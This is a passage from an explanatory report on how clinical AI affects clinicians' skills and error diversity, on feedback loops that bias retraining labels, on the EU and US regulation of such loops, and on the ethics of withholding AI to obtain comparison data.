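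Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But over three years, doctors may improve for other reasons, which can hide a loss of skill. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be good for patients, but a reserve of AI-free cases scattered among assisted ones would then measure doctors at their worst. Longer periods without AI might give a fairer baseline. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the Polish study's title,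 recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

Raters of language models might change in a similar way. Someone who reads AI-written answers all day may start to see their style as normal, even if no AI helps her choose between them. A developer could test for this by having experienced raters and newcomers rate the same answers.

### Novices who learned from the AI

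Working with AI can also improve unaided judgement. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which medical novices diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans. In the first experiment, each novice had AI input during training, during practice on real patients' scans, in both phases or in neither.

Novices who had no AI in either phase were right 68% of the time. Those who had it only in training reached 71% on their own, so they had learned something from it. Accuracy was 75% with AI only in practice and 81% with AI in both phases. Novices with AI in only one phase raised fewer false alarms than those without it, but they also caught a smaller share of the cancers. Only the group with AI in both phases improved on both measures, although its increase in cancers caught was of borderline statistical significance.

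The second experiment is closer to the Polish question. One group used the AI for the first 15 practice cases, then diagnosed 15 more without it. On those last 15, they were about 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had never used the AI.

He, Li and colleagues also measured whether the novices made the same mistakes. This matters because a hospital may ask a second doctor for an opinion and a third to break a tie. If novices who are right 68% of the time made unrelated mistakes, a majority of three would be right 76% of the time. Simulated committees of novices without AI scored about 6 points below what unrelated mistakes would predict, because the novices tended to misread the same scans. The shortfall was only 2 points when the novices had AI during practice.

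Some of this improvement is automatic, since people who make fewer mistakes have fewer in common. The table therefore compares the proportion of other novices who made the same mistake with the error rate, which is roughly what that proportion would be if mistakes were unrelated.

| AI available | Error rate | Others who made the same mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 32% | 47% |
| In practice only | 25% | 26% |
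| In training and practice | 19% | 21% |

In the first experiment, the novices' errors became more varied. The result of the second is less clear. Among novices who had never used AI, the share was 30% and the error rate about 23%. Among those who had used it for the first half of practice, the share was 20% and the error rate 13%, so the gap between the two was about 7 points in both groups.

These results show that AI assistance need not make people think alike, but varied errors don't show that people are independent of the AI. When the AI was wrong, novices who used it in practice still agreed with it about a third of the time. They also had more to learn than the Polish doctors, and less skill to lose. He, Li and colleagues think it helped that the novices had to combine the AI's probabilities and listed features into their own diagnosis, but the experiments did not test this explanation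 or show what happens after years of use.

### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't prescribe a reserve, tags or any other method.

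The wording may not cover the most common loop in medicine. Davis and colleagues noted in 2022 that healthcare still relied mostly on static models that developers update from time to time. On a narrow reading, a model that stays fixed until its developer releases a successor doesn't "continue to learn", even if the developer trains the successor on records the first model influenced. The Act's provisions on monitoring after sale may be more useful here. One of its recitals says this monitoring should, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems. Vaid and colleagues found such an interaction in their simulations, where one model's successful warnings distorted the data for another.

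These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new deadlines as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as those used in employment (previously 2 August 2026). The rules for devices could change again before the 2028 deadline. The European Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device law the main framework for them, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

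The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles retraining through predetermined change control plans. A developer can describe future changes when it first applies to sell a device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the developer will collect data and retrain and test the model, and assess the benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding and does not require labels from clinicians who worked without the AI. But a plan is a natural place for a developer to commit to collecting them, because it must specify the test before it knows the result.

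Without such labels, a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group at the UK's medicines regulator. It lists accuracy, sensitivity and similar measures as ways to detect a change in the relationship between patients' data and their diagnoses. These measures all compare the model's output with recorded labels, so if clinicians' diagnoses have shifted towards the model's, the scores will stay high or even rise.

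### Withholding a helpful AI

A reserve raises an ethical problem if the AI works. At the detection rates in MASAI, screening 144,000 women without AI would find about 200 fewer cancers than screening them with it. Some of those 200 cancers might be overdiagnosed, and others would be found later, but some women would probably be worse off. Radiologists would also have to do about 132,000 more readings. The benefit would go mostly to future patients, who would get a model whose errors are better understood.

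The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the AI helps. Patients in the Polish centres did not have to consent to having the AI on or off, partly because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. Budzyń and his co-authors noted in their reply that several randomised trials had found a benefit, while many observational studies had not. A hospital that gives everyone the AI while its benefit is uncertain may be giving some patients worse care than they would get without it, and the hospital could not tell because it would have no comparison group.

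For mammograms and biopsies, a hospital can largely avoid the dilemma by giving every patient the AI-assisted reading and later asking another specialist, who has not seen the AI's output, to read a random sample of the stored images. If the specialist finds a missed cancer, the hospital can recall the patient. This takes up the specialist's time, and she may read less carefully when she knows that the patient's care doesn't depend on her.

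In colonoscopy, a second reading can't replace a reserve of cases examined without AI, because the recording shows only the parts of the bowel that the first doctor chose to inspect. A second reading is even less useful for an intensive-care alarm, because no later review can show whether a patient would have survived without the treatment the alarm prompted. A hospital could find out by switching the alarm off for randomly chosen patients, but some might die as a result. It might be able to justify this only for patients whose scores are close to the threshold, where doctors are least sure that an alarm helps, and it would then learn little about the patients with the highest scores.
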